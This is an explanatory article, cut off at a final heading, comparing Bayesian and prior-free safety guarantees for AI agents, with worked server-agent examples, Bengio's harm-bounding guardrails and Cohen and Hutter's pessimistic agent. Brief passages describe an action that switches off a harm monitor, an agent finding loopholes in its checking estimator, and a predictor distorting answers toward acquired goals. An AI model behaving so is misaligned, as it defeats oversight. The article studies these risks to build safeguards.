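# Safety guarantees for AI decision making that do not depend on a prior

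## What a prior does, and what a guarantee without one says

A safety guarantee for an AI agent is a proved limit on how often, or how badly, the agent will do harm. In the Bayesian tradition, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief, the proof starts from a prior, which is the set of probabilities the agent assigns to hypotheses about the world before it sees any data. The agent's designer chooses these probabilities, and a limit that depends on them may not hold if they are chosen poorly.

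Statisticians and computer scientists have also looked for guarantees that need no prior. Such a guarantee holds for every distribution or environment in a stated class, without giving any member more weight than another. Four families of methods offer these guarantees: PAC bounds, conformal prediction, minimax regret and imprecise probability.

### How a Bayesian agent decides

*What Keeps a Bayesian Awake At Night?* (Bruinsma, Foong and Turner, 2021) divides Bayesian decision making into three steps. First, someone writes down a probability model of everything relevant, known and unknown. Applying the rules of probability to the model and the data then gives a posterior, the updated probabilities of the hypotheses. Finally, the agent picks the action with the best expected result under the posterior.

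Suppose an AI agent administers servers. A person has supervised 1,000 of its commands, and the log records no harm. The agent is now considering a new command, which is either benign or hazardous. It can act (run the command), ask a person first, or refuse. The payoffs are as follows, where p is the probability that the command is hazardous.

| Choice | Benign | Hazardous | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
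| Act | 10 | −100 | 10 − 110p |
| Ask a person | 7 | −5 | 7 − 12p |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent should act when p is below 3/98, or about 0.03, because the expected value of acting, 10 − 110p, is then larger than that of asking, 7 − 12p. It should ask when p is between 0.03 and 7/12, or about 0.58, because the expected value of asking is still positive, and refuse when p is higher. If nobody were available to ask, acting would be better than refusing whenever p was below about 0.09, so the chance to ask makes the agent more careful about acting alone.

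All of this takes p as given, but p depends on the agent's prior. Suppose the agent considers only two hypotheses, that one command in 1,000 is hazardous or that one in ten is. If it starts with even odds, p is about 0.05 and it asks. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observed data under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to sum to one. A harmless command has probability 0.999 under the milder hypothesis and 0.9 under the dangerous one, so each harmless command cuts the odds of the dangerous hypothesis by about a tenth. After nine harmless commands, p has dropped to 0.029 and the agent begins to act. An agent that started 99% sure of the dangerous hypothesis would need 53 harmless commands before it began to act. By the end of the log, the two agents' values of p are almost equal.

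Different priors do not always lead to the same decision, though. A more realistic agent allows for every hazard rate between 0 and 1, usually by placing a Beta distribution over the unknown rate, as *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026) illustrates. The distribution's two parameters work like counts of imaginary earlier observations, to which the agent adds the real ones. Parameters of 1 and 1 make every rate equally likely beforehand, and after 1,000 harmless commands they give p = 1/1,002. Parameters of 2 and 2 give 2/1,004. The agent acts in both cases. With the same log and payoffs, parameters of 50 and 50, equivalent to 100 earlier commands of which half were hazardous, give p = 50/1,100, or about 0.045, and the agent asks.

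Haußmann and colleagues note that the prior's influence fades as data accumulate, provided the model is well specified. But data can only separate hypotheses that predict different data. If two hypotheses disagree only about whether situations absent from the log are hazardous, they fit the log equally well, and the odds between them stay as the designer set them. The designer can choose a prior by encoding expert knowledge, by picking the least informative distribution that respects known constraints, or by favouring simple theories, as in the "Scientist AI" that *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes as a safer kind of system.

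### Loss, risk and the class of environments

A loss is a number that measures how bad an outcome is. It can be the payoff with its sign reversed, or 1 if harm occurs and 0 if it does not. Risk is the expected loss, so with the 1-or-0 loss, the risk is the probability of harm. The risk of a given way of acting depends on the environment, and the agent does not know which environment it is in.

*Introduction to the Analysis of Probabilistic Decision-Making Algorithms* (Kristiadi, 2025) uses a medical example to compare two ways of making a decision when the true situation is unknown. A doctor with beliefs about what a patient has can prescribe the treatment that does best on average under those beliefs. A public health body that must write one guideline for colds, malaria and Covid-19 can instead choose the guideline whose worst result across the three diseases is least bad. That guideline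 may not be the best one for any of the three.

The list of diseases in that example is a hypothesis class, the set of possible environments or models that a method considers. For the server agent, the class might contain two hazard rates or all possible ones. Bayesian safety proofs commonly need realizability, the assumption that the true environment is in the class. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) derive limits on the probability of harm that a guardrail could use to reject risky actions. These limits depend on the true theory having a prior weight above zero. Learning theorists often use "realizable" more narrowly. In *Realizable Learning is All You Need* (2021), a problem is realizable if some hypothesis in the class has zero loss, and "agnostic" learning drops that condition.

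The last basic term, exchangeability, is a property of the data. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe a sequence as exchangeable if it is equally likely to appear in any order. More exactly, its joint distribution stays the same under every reordering. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but draws don't have to be independent to be exchangeable. Names drawn from a hat without replacement are exchangeable, even though each draw changes what is left. The commands in the server log and the new command are exchangeable if all 1,001 come from one well-shuffled pool. The commands are not exchangeable if the operators gave the agent easy jobs first and are now moving on to harder ones.

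### Average and worst case

Write H for the hypothesis class, ν for an environment in it, π(ν) for the prior weight of that environment and R(ν) for the agent's risk there. A Bayesian guarantee, before any data come in, has the form

Σ π(ν) R(ν) ≤ ε, with the sum running over all ν in H.

A prior-free guarantee has the form

R(ν) ≤ ε for every ν in H.

Melis (2026), in *The Right Call for Software Benchmarking*, meets the same contrast in an unglamorous setting, the choice of the fastest program from noisy timings. Suppose a procedure picks correctly with probability 0.95. A frequentist, who treats the unknown quantity as fixed and the data as random, means at least 0.95 "no matter what" the true difference in speed is. A Bayesian means 0.95 on average over the possible differences, given the prior. (The procedure that Melis proposes can also abstain when the timings do not settle the matter,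 much as the server agent can ask.)

The worst-case form implies the average form for any prior on the class, but the converse is false. The average form implies only that an environment with prior weight w has a risk of at most ε/w, since every other term in the sum might be zero. If ε is 0.001, an environment with prior weight one half has a risk of at most 0.002, but one with prior weight 0.001 can have a risk of 1, so the agent may do harm there every time without violating the guarantee.

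Ordinary statistics has a similar gap. A credible interval is a range that holds the unknown quantity with a stated posterior probability, and its coverage is the probability that it contains the true value. Harris and Breheny (2025), in *A New Perspective on High Dimensional Confidence Intervals*, prove that if the model of the data is right, the coverage of such intervals, averaged over the prior, is exactly the stated figure. They then look at 80% intervals for a quantity with a bell-shaped prior centred on 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and a single measurement whose error has the same spread. Coverage is above 80% where the prior is dense and below 80% where it is thin. It works out to roughly 93% when the true value is 0, 43% when it is 2 and 12% when it is 3. This is a problem for safety because the environments a designer thought unlikely are often the ones where a guarantee is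 most needed.

The two forms of guarantee can become equivalent in the limit of unlimited time. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* studies regret, the gap between what an agent earned and what a stated comparison policy would have earned, for agents that weigh the distant future more and more heavily. If the class of environments is countable and the prior gives every member some weight, average regret under the prior shrinks to zero exactly when regret shrinks to zero in each environment separately. In the limit, the size of the prior weights therefore stops mattering, as long as none is zero. It still matters at any finite time, which is when harm happens.

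Bayesian and prior-free guarantees also differ in what they treat as random. A Bayesian can make a claim about the observed log, such as that, given these 1,000 harmless commands, the next one is hazardous with probability 0.001. Most prior-free guarantees are about the procedure. For instance, whatever the true hazard rate, at most 5% of the logs that might have arisen would lead the procedure to a bound that is too low. Someone with one particular log cannot tell whether it is among that 5%. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019), on planning when the effects of actions are uncertain, also warns that without a good prior, one may need an excessive amount of data before the guarantee is useful.

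### What takes the place of the prior

A guarantee that does not depend on a prior can still depend on other assumptions. Gelman (2019), in *guarantee is another word for assumption*, argued that anyone who claims a guarantee for a statistical method is admitting to an assumption. Readers of the post offered counterexamples, citing results about prediction that hold for every possible sequence of data, including the worst one an adversary could choose. Gelman agreed that algorithms can have such guarantees, but held that guarantees about accuracy typically depend on a model.

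The any-sequence results are real, and it is worth seeing how they manage it. Steinhardt, in *A Fervent Defense of Frequentist Statistics*, uses the example of a gambler who can watch other people bet before placing a bet on each race. After fairly few races the gambler can be sure of doing almost as well as the best of them, however the races turn out. The promise is relative: if all the others are hopeless, the gambler may lose heavily too. A cap on actual harm needs more than this, and four kinds of assumption commonly supply it. (Whether they are priors under another name is a separate dispute.)

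One assumption is that the data are independent, or at least exchangeable, so that the log is a fair sample of what comes next. In a comment on Steinhardt's essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky described a case where this may not hold. A self-improving AI has always produced smiles by making people happy, but it changes its approach once it becomes smart enough to see another way. Every past observation is favourable, but all of them come from before the change.

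Another is a bounded loss. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true average, requires a known lowest and highest value, as Kristiadi points out. In the server example, an event with a probability of one in a million per command would appear in only about one of every 1,000 logs of 1,000 commands. If its cost has no upper limit, it can account for most of the true risk without appearing in the log. The example rules this out by assumption, because the payoffs in the table run only from −100 to 10.

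The class of environments may also have to be restricted. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes a pair of environments in which the first action determines all later loss. In one environment, one action leads to the smallest possible loss forever and the other to the largest. In the second environment, the actions are swapped. No policy has low regret in both. This is a trap, a situation in which one action causes a loss that no later action can undo, and the usual theory excludes such pairs from the class.

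Finally, the designer may know of a safe action. Refusing has a value of 0 in both columns of the table, so the agent can work out its consequences without any probabilities. That zero is also an assumption, since refusing to install a security patch, for example, can do harm. If refusing is safe, an agent that refuses everything satisfies any limit on harm in every environment, but it is useless. A worst-case bound on harm therefore means little unless we also know how much work the agent still gets done under it.

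### The four families and what they deliver

PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The idea goes back to Leslie Valiant's 1984 paper "A Theory of the Learnable". Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, counts that paper among the founding works of computational learning theory. A PAC bound uses test results to set an upper limit on the true failure rate, with a stated level of confidence in that limit.

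Conformal prediction uses labelled past cases to calibrate the output of any predictive model. The result is a set of possible answers that contains the true one with a chosen probability, or a threshold on a score. For a new command, the set might be "benign" alone or "benign or hazardous", which would be a reason to ask. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that the guarantee holds even for a bad model, but the sets become larger, sometimes so large that they exclude nothing.

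Minimax regret methods look for the policy that minimizes the largest regret over all environments in a class, and they give a bound on that regret. The bound limits how much worse the agent does because it does not know its environment, but it is not a limit on harm.

Imprecise probability replaces the single prior with a credal set, a set of probability distributions that represents uncertainty no single distribution captures. Each action then has an interval of expected payoffs. If the server agent assumes only that p is between 0 and 0.05, its expected payoff is between 4.5 and 10 for acting and between 6.4 and 7 for asking. An agent that chooses the action with the highest lower expectation, the lower end of the interval, will ask.

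## Bayesian agents and the safety bounds they offer

A log of 1,000 harmless commands fits many hazard rates almost equally well. The probability of such a log is about 0.37 if one command in 1,000 is hazardous and about 0.999 if one in a million is. The log is less than three times as likely under the lower rate, so the agent's estimate still depends heavily on its prior.

An agent that starts from the Beta(1, 1) prior puts the risk of the next command at about 1 in 1,000, as before. A more confident designer might choose Beta(1, 999,999), equivalent to a million earlier commands of which one was hazardous. With the same log, the agent then estimates the risk at 1/1,001,000, or about 1 in a million.

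Under the payoffs used so far, both agents act, because both estimates are far below 0.03. If the loss from a hazardous command were 100,000 instead of 100, perhaps because it destroys the only backups, acting would beat asking only if p were below about 0.00003. The first agent would ask until it had seen about 33,000 harmless commands. The second agent would act at once. If 1 in 1,000 commands is actually hazardous, the second agent would run about 30 hazardous commands, losing 100,000 each time, before its estimate rose enough for it to start asking.

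### AIXI and dogmatic priors

A designer could try to avoid such choices by deriving the prior from something more general than an opinion about servers. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, has a prior of this kind. The agent considers every environment that a program could simulate and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward, counting later rewards for less. Its "universal" prior gives each of these environments some weight. In a standard version, the weight halves with each extra bit in the shortest program that describes the environment. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but theorists have used it as an ideal to compare other agents against.

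The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so someone still has to choose a language. The choice hardly matters for pure prediction. Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that changing the language changes the number of wrong predictions by at most a constant, but they prove that an agent that acts has no such guarantee.

Leike and Hutter's proof starts from any policy π (a rule for choosing actions) that a program can carry out. Let ξ be the average of all environments under an ordinary universal prior, with rewards between 0 and 1. They construct an environment ν that behaves like ξ while the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation, an outcome they call "hell". Their new prior, which they call dogmatic, puts a weight of 1/2 on ν and ε/2 on ξ, where ε is a small number. If ε is 0.01, ν has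 about 99% of the total weight.

While the agent follows π, ν and ξ predict the same observations, so no evidence can shift weight from one to the other. Deviating is worth nothing in ν and at most 1 in ξ, which makes it worth at most ε/(1 + ε) on average. Following π is worth the same in both. As long as that value stays above ε, we have

value of deviating ≤ ε/(1 + ε) < ε < value of following π,

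and the agent never deviates. It therefore never finds out that the threat was empty.

The policy can be very bad. If the agent earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly, a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI on a policy that gets one bit in three right, which is worse than guessing. In the server example, if the original payoffs are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, running every command has a value of 1 − p. With ε at 0.01, a dogmatic prior could keep the agent running every command until it expected 99% of them to be hazardous. Refusing every command has a value of 0.91 on the same scale, so another dogmatic prior could make the agent do that instead.

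Leike and Hutter consider such priors unnatural, but they know of no definition of "natural" that would settle the choice. One could require a language that can run programs from a reference language with few extra bits. The dogmatic prior with ε at 0.01 meets this requirement with only seven. One could also require that translation in the other direction take few extra bits, but someone would still have to choose the reference language.

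Leike and Hutter extend the result from AIXI to Bayesian reinforcement learners in general, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to classes of environments that do not contain the average ξ. There is an exception when the environments in the class have no traps, so the agent can always recover from its actions, and the agent looks further and further ahead over time.

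More exploration would help the agent discover that the threat is false. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws a hypothesis at random from its posterior and acts as if it were true. But exploration can itself be unsafe. Leike and Hutter point out that BayesExp, an agent that explores enough to overcome its prior in the long run, has to take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

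### When the truth is outside the class

A dogmatic prior causes trouble even when the true environment is in the class. Leaving the true environment out causes other problems that more data may not solve.

Bengio and colleagues give an example with three coins. One lands heads with a probability p above one half, one is fair, and one lands heads with probability 1 − p. The prior splits evenly between the two biased coins and gives the fair coin zero weight, but the fair coin is the one in use.

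Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the heads-biased coin by p/(1 − p), and each tail divides them by the same factor. If p is 0.9, the factor is 9, so a lead of three heads gives odds of 729 to 1. A later lead of three tails gives 729 to 1 the other way. The lead is a random walk that, with probability 1, eventually exceeds any number in both directions, so the posterior never settles. The agent keeps becoming almost certain of one wrong theory and then almost certain of the other. If a single theory had been closest to the truth, the posterior would have settled on it, but here two are equally close.

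An agent that acts can also be misled into choosing badly. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes an agent that receives good or bad observations and chooses between two actions, one with a larger penalty than the other. Its actions do not affect the observations, so it should always choose the action with the smaller penalty. However, it gives some weight to hypotheses in which the action with the larger penalty leads to good observations later.

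The observations then start to repeat a message in Morse code that a long run of good observations will follow if the agent takes the costly action until a certain turn. The agent complies, but the reward doesn't come. A new message contains an apology for the lie and the same kind of promise for a later turn.

Whether the agent keeps complying depends on its prior. Suppose that, for every turn n, it gives fairly high weight to the hypothesis that the messages continue until turn n and the promise then comes true, and that every other hypothesis makes Morse code very unlikely. Each broken promise then refutes one of these hypotheses, and a similar one becomes the most probable. The agent stops complying only when the promised rewards are too far in the future to outweigh what it loses by complying, and by then it has wasted a substantial share of its expected lifetime.

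No environment in the agent's class is a trap, and the agent would eventually learn to act well in any of them. But the class does not include the environment that keeps making false promises. The essay acknowledges that the prior in this example is contrived. Under a prior that favours simple programs, the hypothesis that the message is true might have no more weight than the hypothesis that doing the opposite brings the reward.

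### Bounding harm by the worst plausible theory

An agent can be more cautious by looking at individual theories instead of averaging over them. Bengio and colleagues introduce the idea with a committee whose members hold different theories, all compatible with the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If that member is in the minority, the committee's average estimate of harm may be too low, but the highest estimate cannot be lower than the correct member's estimate.

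An agent that used the highest harm estimate from any conceivable theory would rule out almost every action, so it has to discard the implausible theories without discarding the true one. This is easiest when the observations are independent draws from one distribution and no two theories are identical, because the posterior then converges on the true theory. From some point on, the theory with the largest product of posterior and predicted harm will predict at least as much harm as the true theory does, but the proof gives no way to tell when that point has been reached.

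An agent that changes its behaviour as it learns also changes the data it sees, so its observations are not independent draws. For this case, Bengio and colleagues prove a bound that holds at every step. Let w₀ be the prior weight of the true theory and wₜ its posterior at time t. For the next observation z, let P*(z) be its probability under the true theory, and m(z) its average probability under all theories, weighted by the current posterior. Bayes' rule gives

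wₜ₊₁ = wₜ P*(z) / m(z).

Since z really comes from the true theory, the expected value of 1/wₜ₊₁ is

Σ P*(z) · m(z) / (wₜ P*(z)) = Σ m(z) / wₜ ≤ 1/wₜ,

with the sum running over the observations that are possible under the true theory. So 1/wₜ never rises in expectation. Mathematicians call such a quantity a supermartingale. Ville's inequality, from 1939, implies that a non-negative supermartingale has at most a 1 in k chance of ever reaching k times its starting value. If a stock price behaved this way and had a better chance than that, an investor could profit on average by buying the stock and waiting for the rise. Setting k to 1/δ gives the result that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

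wₜ ≥ δ w₀ at every time t.

The true theory's weight may fall, but it is unlikely ever to drop below δ times its prior weight. No better bound holds in general. Bengio and colleagues construct a case with two theories in which the first observation is misleading with probability δ and every later observation is equally likely under both, so a misleading first observation permanently lowers the true theory's weight.

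A guardrail can use this to decide which theories to keep. It ranks them by posterior and keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. The combined posterior is never more than 1, so the true theory is kept whenever wₜ is at least α. If α is below δw₀, then with probability at least 1 − δ this is so at every step, and

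true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm among the theories kept

for every action the agent considers. The guardrail rejects an action if the right-hand side is above a chosen limit, C.

The guarantee depends on the prior because the cut-off α must be below δw₀, where w₀ is the prior weight of the true theory. Nobody knows w₀, because nobody knows which theory is true. If there are 1,024 equally likely theories and δ is 0.05, the cut-off must be below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. If the true theory has a prior weight of one in a billion, the cut-off must be below 0.00000000005, and the guardrail may have to keep many false theories as well.

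The bound can fail to protect the server agent when the cut-off α doesn't match the prior. The agent has two theories, one with a hazard rate of 1 in 1,000 and one with a rate of 1 in 10. With even prior odds and δ at 0.05, α must be below 0.025. If α is 0.02, the guardrail keeps the dangerous theory until the agent has seen 38 harmless commands, whereas the ordinary Bayesian agent began to act after nine. But if the designer gives the dangerous theory a prior weight of 1% and leaves α at 0.02, the guardrail drops that theory before the first command, and the bound gives no protection if the theory is true.

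The result is therefore partly a worst-case guarantee, because it holds in each environment whose prior weight is above α/δ, rather than on average over environments. It still depends on the prior, which determines the environments it covers.

### The exploding-bandit experiment

Bengio and colleagues tested these guardrails in a simulated problem small enough for a computer to calculate the posterior exactly. In each episode the agent chooses from ten actions, called arms. Ten binary features describe each arm, and a hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features add to the reward. The agent starts by treating all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely. Each reward also includes random noise.

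An episode lasts at most 25 steps. If a reward exceeds a set threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends, so the agent's pursuit of reward conflicts with its safety. The episode also ends if the guardrail rejects all ten arms. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes with each of four guardrails, for several values of C.

| Guardrail | Rejects an action if | Result |
|---|---|---|
| True theory, for comparison | The actual probability of harm is above C | Almost no deaths for small C, many at C = 0.1 |
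| Posterior average | The average probability of harm under the posterior is above C | No deaths for small C, frequent deaths for larger C |
| Cautious, assuming independent data | The theory with the largest product of posterior and harm predicts a probability above C | Very conservative |
| Cautious, without that assumption | Any theory kept under the cut-off α predicts a probability above C | Depends strongly on α |

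Even the guardrail that uses the true theory allows many deaths at C = 0.1. If every action had a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 steps would be about 93%. A whole deployment can therefore be much riskier than the limit on each action. For the server agent, a risk of 1 in 1,000 per command means a 63% chance of at least one hazardous command over 1,000 commands.

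With α close to 1, the last guardrail in the table keeps few theories and rarely rejects anything, so deaths are frequent. The agent earns more reward, up to a point, but at C = 0.1 early deaths become common enough to reduce the reward too. With α close to 0, the guardrail rejects almost every action, so there are few deaths and little reward. For values in between, it performs much like the posterior average, sometimes with less reward and more deaths. The theorem requires a cut-off below 0.00005, which is at the cautious end of this range.

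A separate test, without rejections or deaths, measured how often the cautious estimate was at least as high as the true probability of harm. For larger values of α, this happened much more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly for less dangerous actions. When α was large, the estimate was usually too low for actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, so a guardrail with a good overall record can still fail on dangerous actions.

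An exact posterior over 1,024 theories is easy to compute, but a realistic world model would need an approximation. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio argues that more computing power should bring the approximation closer to the true posterior, without requiring endless data. He also lists unsolved problems, including how to limit excessive caution, how to search quickly for a cautious theory, and how to keep the agent that proposes actions from learning to find loopholes in the estimator that checks them.

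### Harm that nobody records

The bound depends on the data about harm being correct. The server log lists 1,000 commands as harmless, but one of them may have corrupted a backup that nobody has opened since.

Bengio and colleagues compare two theories that differ only in whether they define harm as what actually happens or as what the records show. As long as the recording works, both theories predict the same data, so the records provide no evidence for one over the other.

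If the recording fails, the evidence favours the wrong theory. Suppose a command causes harm with probability 0.9 but also switches off the monitor, so the log shows no harm. The theory that correctly predicts the harm gave that entry a probability of 0.1, while the theory that predicts no harm gave it a probability of 1. This one entry cuts the odds of the correct theory by a factor of ten. From then on, the data show only what was recorded, so the bound applies to recorded harm rather than actual harm.

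A sufficiently small α offers some protection before this happens. The guardrail will then probably keep both theories as long as the recording has never failed. If the first theory counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can reject an action that would tamper with them for the first time.

### The pessimistic agent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) builds caution into the agent's choice of actions instead of adding a guardrail. The agent ranks its models of the world by posterior and takes them from the top until their combined posterior exceeds a chosen threshold β, such as 95%. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models, much as an agent with a set of priors would. If a mentor, such as a human, seems likely to do much better, or if every policy's worst-case expected reward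 is zero, the agent lets the mentor choose.

Their main safety result is about events that have never happened before. For such an event E, the agent will never be the one to cause it for the first time, with probability at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c_E w(μ)).

Here w(μ) is the prior weight of the true environment μ. The constant c_E is the prior weight of a second environment, μ_E, divided by that of μ. The environment μ_E is identical to μ until E happens and gives zero reward from then on.

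The proof uses the same threat of hell that makes a dogmatic prior harmful. Until E happens, μ and μ_E predict the same observations, so their odds don't change. By the argument from Ville's inequality, the posterior on μ is unlikely ever to fall far below its prior, so the same holds for μ_E. If β is close enough to 1, μ_E stays among the models the agent considers. Any plan that causes E then has a worst case of zero, and the agent either picks another plan or lets the mentor choose.

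The designers don't have to describe E in advance, or even think of it, but they must give the agent a class of models that contains the true environment and is rich enough to detect E. They also need a very high β. If w(μ) is 1/1,024 and c_E is 1/1,000, keeping the chance of failure below 5% requires 1 − β to be below about 0.00000005.

Cohen and Hutter regard the factor w(μ) as less of a problem than it looks, because the mentor could control the agent at first and the posterior after that period could serve as the new prior. This new prior may give the true environment a much larger weight. But no data collected before E happens can change the odds between μ and μ_E, so c_E keeps the value that the designer's prior gave it.

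In the limit, the agent performs at least as well as the mentor, and it asks for help less and less often. It can also outperform the mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between a reward of 1 and a reward of one half, and for any β, the agent learns to choose the larger reward more than half the time. But Cohen and Hutter do not say how long the agent takes to reach the mentor's level, and they describe the agent as intractable except with very simple classes of models. The safety theorem also does not distinguish bad events from good ones, so an agent pessimistic enough to avoid an unprecedented disaster may also avoid an unprecedented improvement.

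### Scientist AI

Both designs need a trustworthy posterior over theories of the world. Bengio's group at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montréal, is trying to build a system that approximates one. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* originally proposed combining a world model that generates causal theories with a system that uses them to answer questions. The combined system would only compute probabilities. It could then estimate the harm from another AI's actions and block the risky ones.

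A predictor might still acquire goals during training and distort its answers to serve them. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue formally that this is unlikely under certain conditions. The training data would distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the predictor learns to explain what people say and want instead of imitating them. Training would never reward the predictor for the effects of its answers. Finally, a guardrail would withhold an answer if releasing it raised the predicted odds of harm too far above the odds with no answer.

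The central theorem bounds the probability that training produces a predictor that is dangerous even behind this guardrail. To cause serious harm, a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. The proof assumes that such predictors are rare among those that training could start from, and that training doesn't systematically favour them. The first assumption seems most plausible for harms that need many coordinated errors. The theorem is meant for these harms, not for disasters that a single wrong answer could cause.

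The theorem also measures safety against the Bayesian posterior, not the true environment. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that the posterior can be wrong if the model is misspecified, the data are too few or the prior is bad. The theorem does not cover honest mistakes that result from a lack of data. For the server agent, an honest predictor with a Beta(1, 999,999) prior would put the hazard at about one in a million, even if the true rate were 1 in 1,000.

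As of July 2026, the work was still mostly theoretical. The paper lists requirements for separating claims from facts in the training data, but does not give a complete algorithm. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, which the team proposes to test in experiments. The argument alone does not establish the safety of agents built on the predictor, which LawZero is now researching.

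## PAC bounds on a tested system's failure rate

The safety results for Bayesian agents depend on the prior weight of the true theory, which nobody knows. A tester can put an upper bound on the server agent's failure rate without knowing that weight. The tester treats the log as a random sample of the agent's commands and calculates how far the failure rate in such a sample could plausibly differ from the agent's true rate.

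Let R be the agent's true risk and R̂ its average loss over n test cases. A PAC bound is a proof that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample,

R ≤ R̂ + margin.

In "probably approximately correct", "approximately" refers to the margin and "probably" refers to the confidence level, 1 − δ. The tester chooses δ, the tolerated chance of an unrepresentative sample. The margin shrinks as the sample size n grows.

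### A log without failures

Suppose each command is hazardous with the same unknown probability p, regardless of what came before. Then n commands in a row are all harmless with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to δ:

p = 1 − δ^(1/n) ≈ ln(1/δ)/n.

If δ is 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3, so a log of 1,000 harmless commands gives an upper bound of about 0.003 on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, the agent would have had less than a 5% chance of producing such a log. This argument applies to each possible rate separately, so the bound doesn't require a prior over the rates.

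Under the original payoffs the agent acts, because 0.003 is below 0.03. If the loss from a hazardous command is 100,000, p has to be below 0.00003 for the agent to act, which takes about 100,000 harmless commands. The Beta(1, 1) agent needed only 33,000 because it used its average estimate of the hazard rate instead of an upper limit. A 95% upper limit from its posterior solves (1 − p)ⁿ⁺¹ = 0.05, so it is almost the same as the PAC bound. The Beta(1, 999,999) agent's result differs much more from the bound. It estimated the risk at one in a million after 1,000 commands, while getting an upper limit of one in a million without a prior takes about three million harmless commands.

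*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a program that passes 4,602 tests, which supports a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 with 99% confidence. This bound holds only if the tester recognises every failure and each case is as likely to come up in testing as in real use. The first condition fails if a corrupted backup goes unnoticed because nobody has opened it, and the second fails if the tests come from a log of jobs that are easier than those in real use.

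### The cost of choosing the best-looking policy

Many test records contain some failures, and some losses are neither 0 nor 1. Hoeffding's inequality covers any independent losses between 0 and 1:

P(R > R̂ + ε) ≤ exp(−2nε²), which gives a margin of √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

For 1,000 commands and a δ of 0.05, the margin is 0.039, which is 13 times the zero-failure bound and high enough that the server agent would have to ask. Hoeffding's inequality is weaker here because it allows for the largest possible random variation, while an average near 0 varies much less than one near 0.5.

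Both bounds assume that the developer chose the policy before seeing the test data. Suppose the developer instead tests 1,000 candidate policies on 1,000 commands each, and every candidate has a true hazard rate of 0.005. Each candidate has a 0.7% chance of finishing its test without a hazard, so about seven will do so. The developer picks one of the seven and falsely certifies that its hazard rate is below 0.003.

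The union bound corrects for this. The probability that at least one of N bounds fails is at most the sum of their failure probabilities. If each fails with probability at most δ/N, all N hold together with probability at least 1 − δ, including the bound for whichever policy the developer picks. In the formulas, ln(N/δ) replaces ln(1/δ).

| Candidate policies | Bound after 1,000 harmless commands | Hoeffding margin |
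|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.039 |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.070 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.017 | 0.092 |

The bound grows only with the logarithm of N, the number of candidate policies, so the developer can choose among a million policies and still get a zero-failure bound below 0.03. But a neural network with a billion 16-bit parameters has 2 to the power of 16 billion possible settings. The natural logarithm of that number is about 11 billion, so the bound is useless unless the test log has billions of entries.

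### PAC-Bayes bounds

The union bound divides δ equally among the candidates, but other divisions work too. The tester can give each candidate h a share P(h), as long as the shares add up to at most 1. For losses between 0 and 1, the bound that Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, take as their starting point is then

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)),

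for all candidates at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. Equal shares of 1/N give the union bound again.

Researchers call P a "prior", but it is only a reference distribution that determines how to divide δ, and nobody has to believe it. The bound is valid for any P that the tester chose without looking at the sample. After 1,000 harmless commands, the zero-failure bound is 0.0037 for a policy given half of δ and 0.017 for one given a millionth. If the tester gave most of δ to the wrong candidates, the certificate for the chosen policy is looser but still valid. With a Bayesian guarantee, a similar mistake can make the stated risk wrong.

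PAC-Bayes bounds extend this to a system that draws h at random from a distribution Q, which may depend on the data. A slightly loosened form of the bound used by Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, is

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln((2 + √(2n))/δ))/(2n)).

Here R(Q) and R̂(Q) are averages over Q. The term KL(Q‖P), the sum of Q(h) ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over all h, measures how far Q is from P. If Q puts all its weight on one h, KL(Q‖P) equals ln(1/P(h)), as before.

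A well-chosen P makes the bound tighter. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) applies this to automatic prompt search, where there are so many possible prompts that an uninformative P can make the bound useless when data are scarce.

### Bounds for large language models

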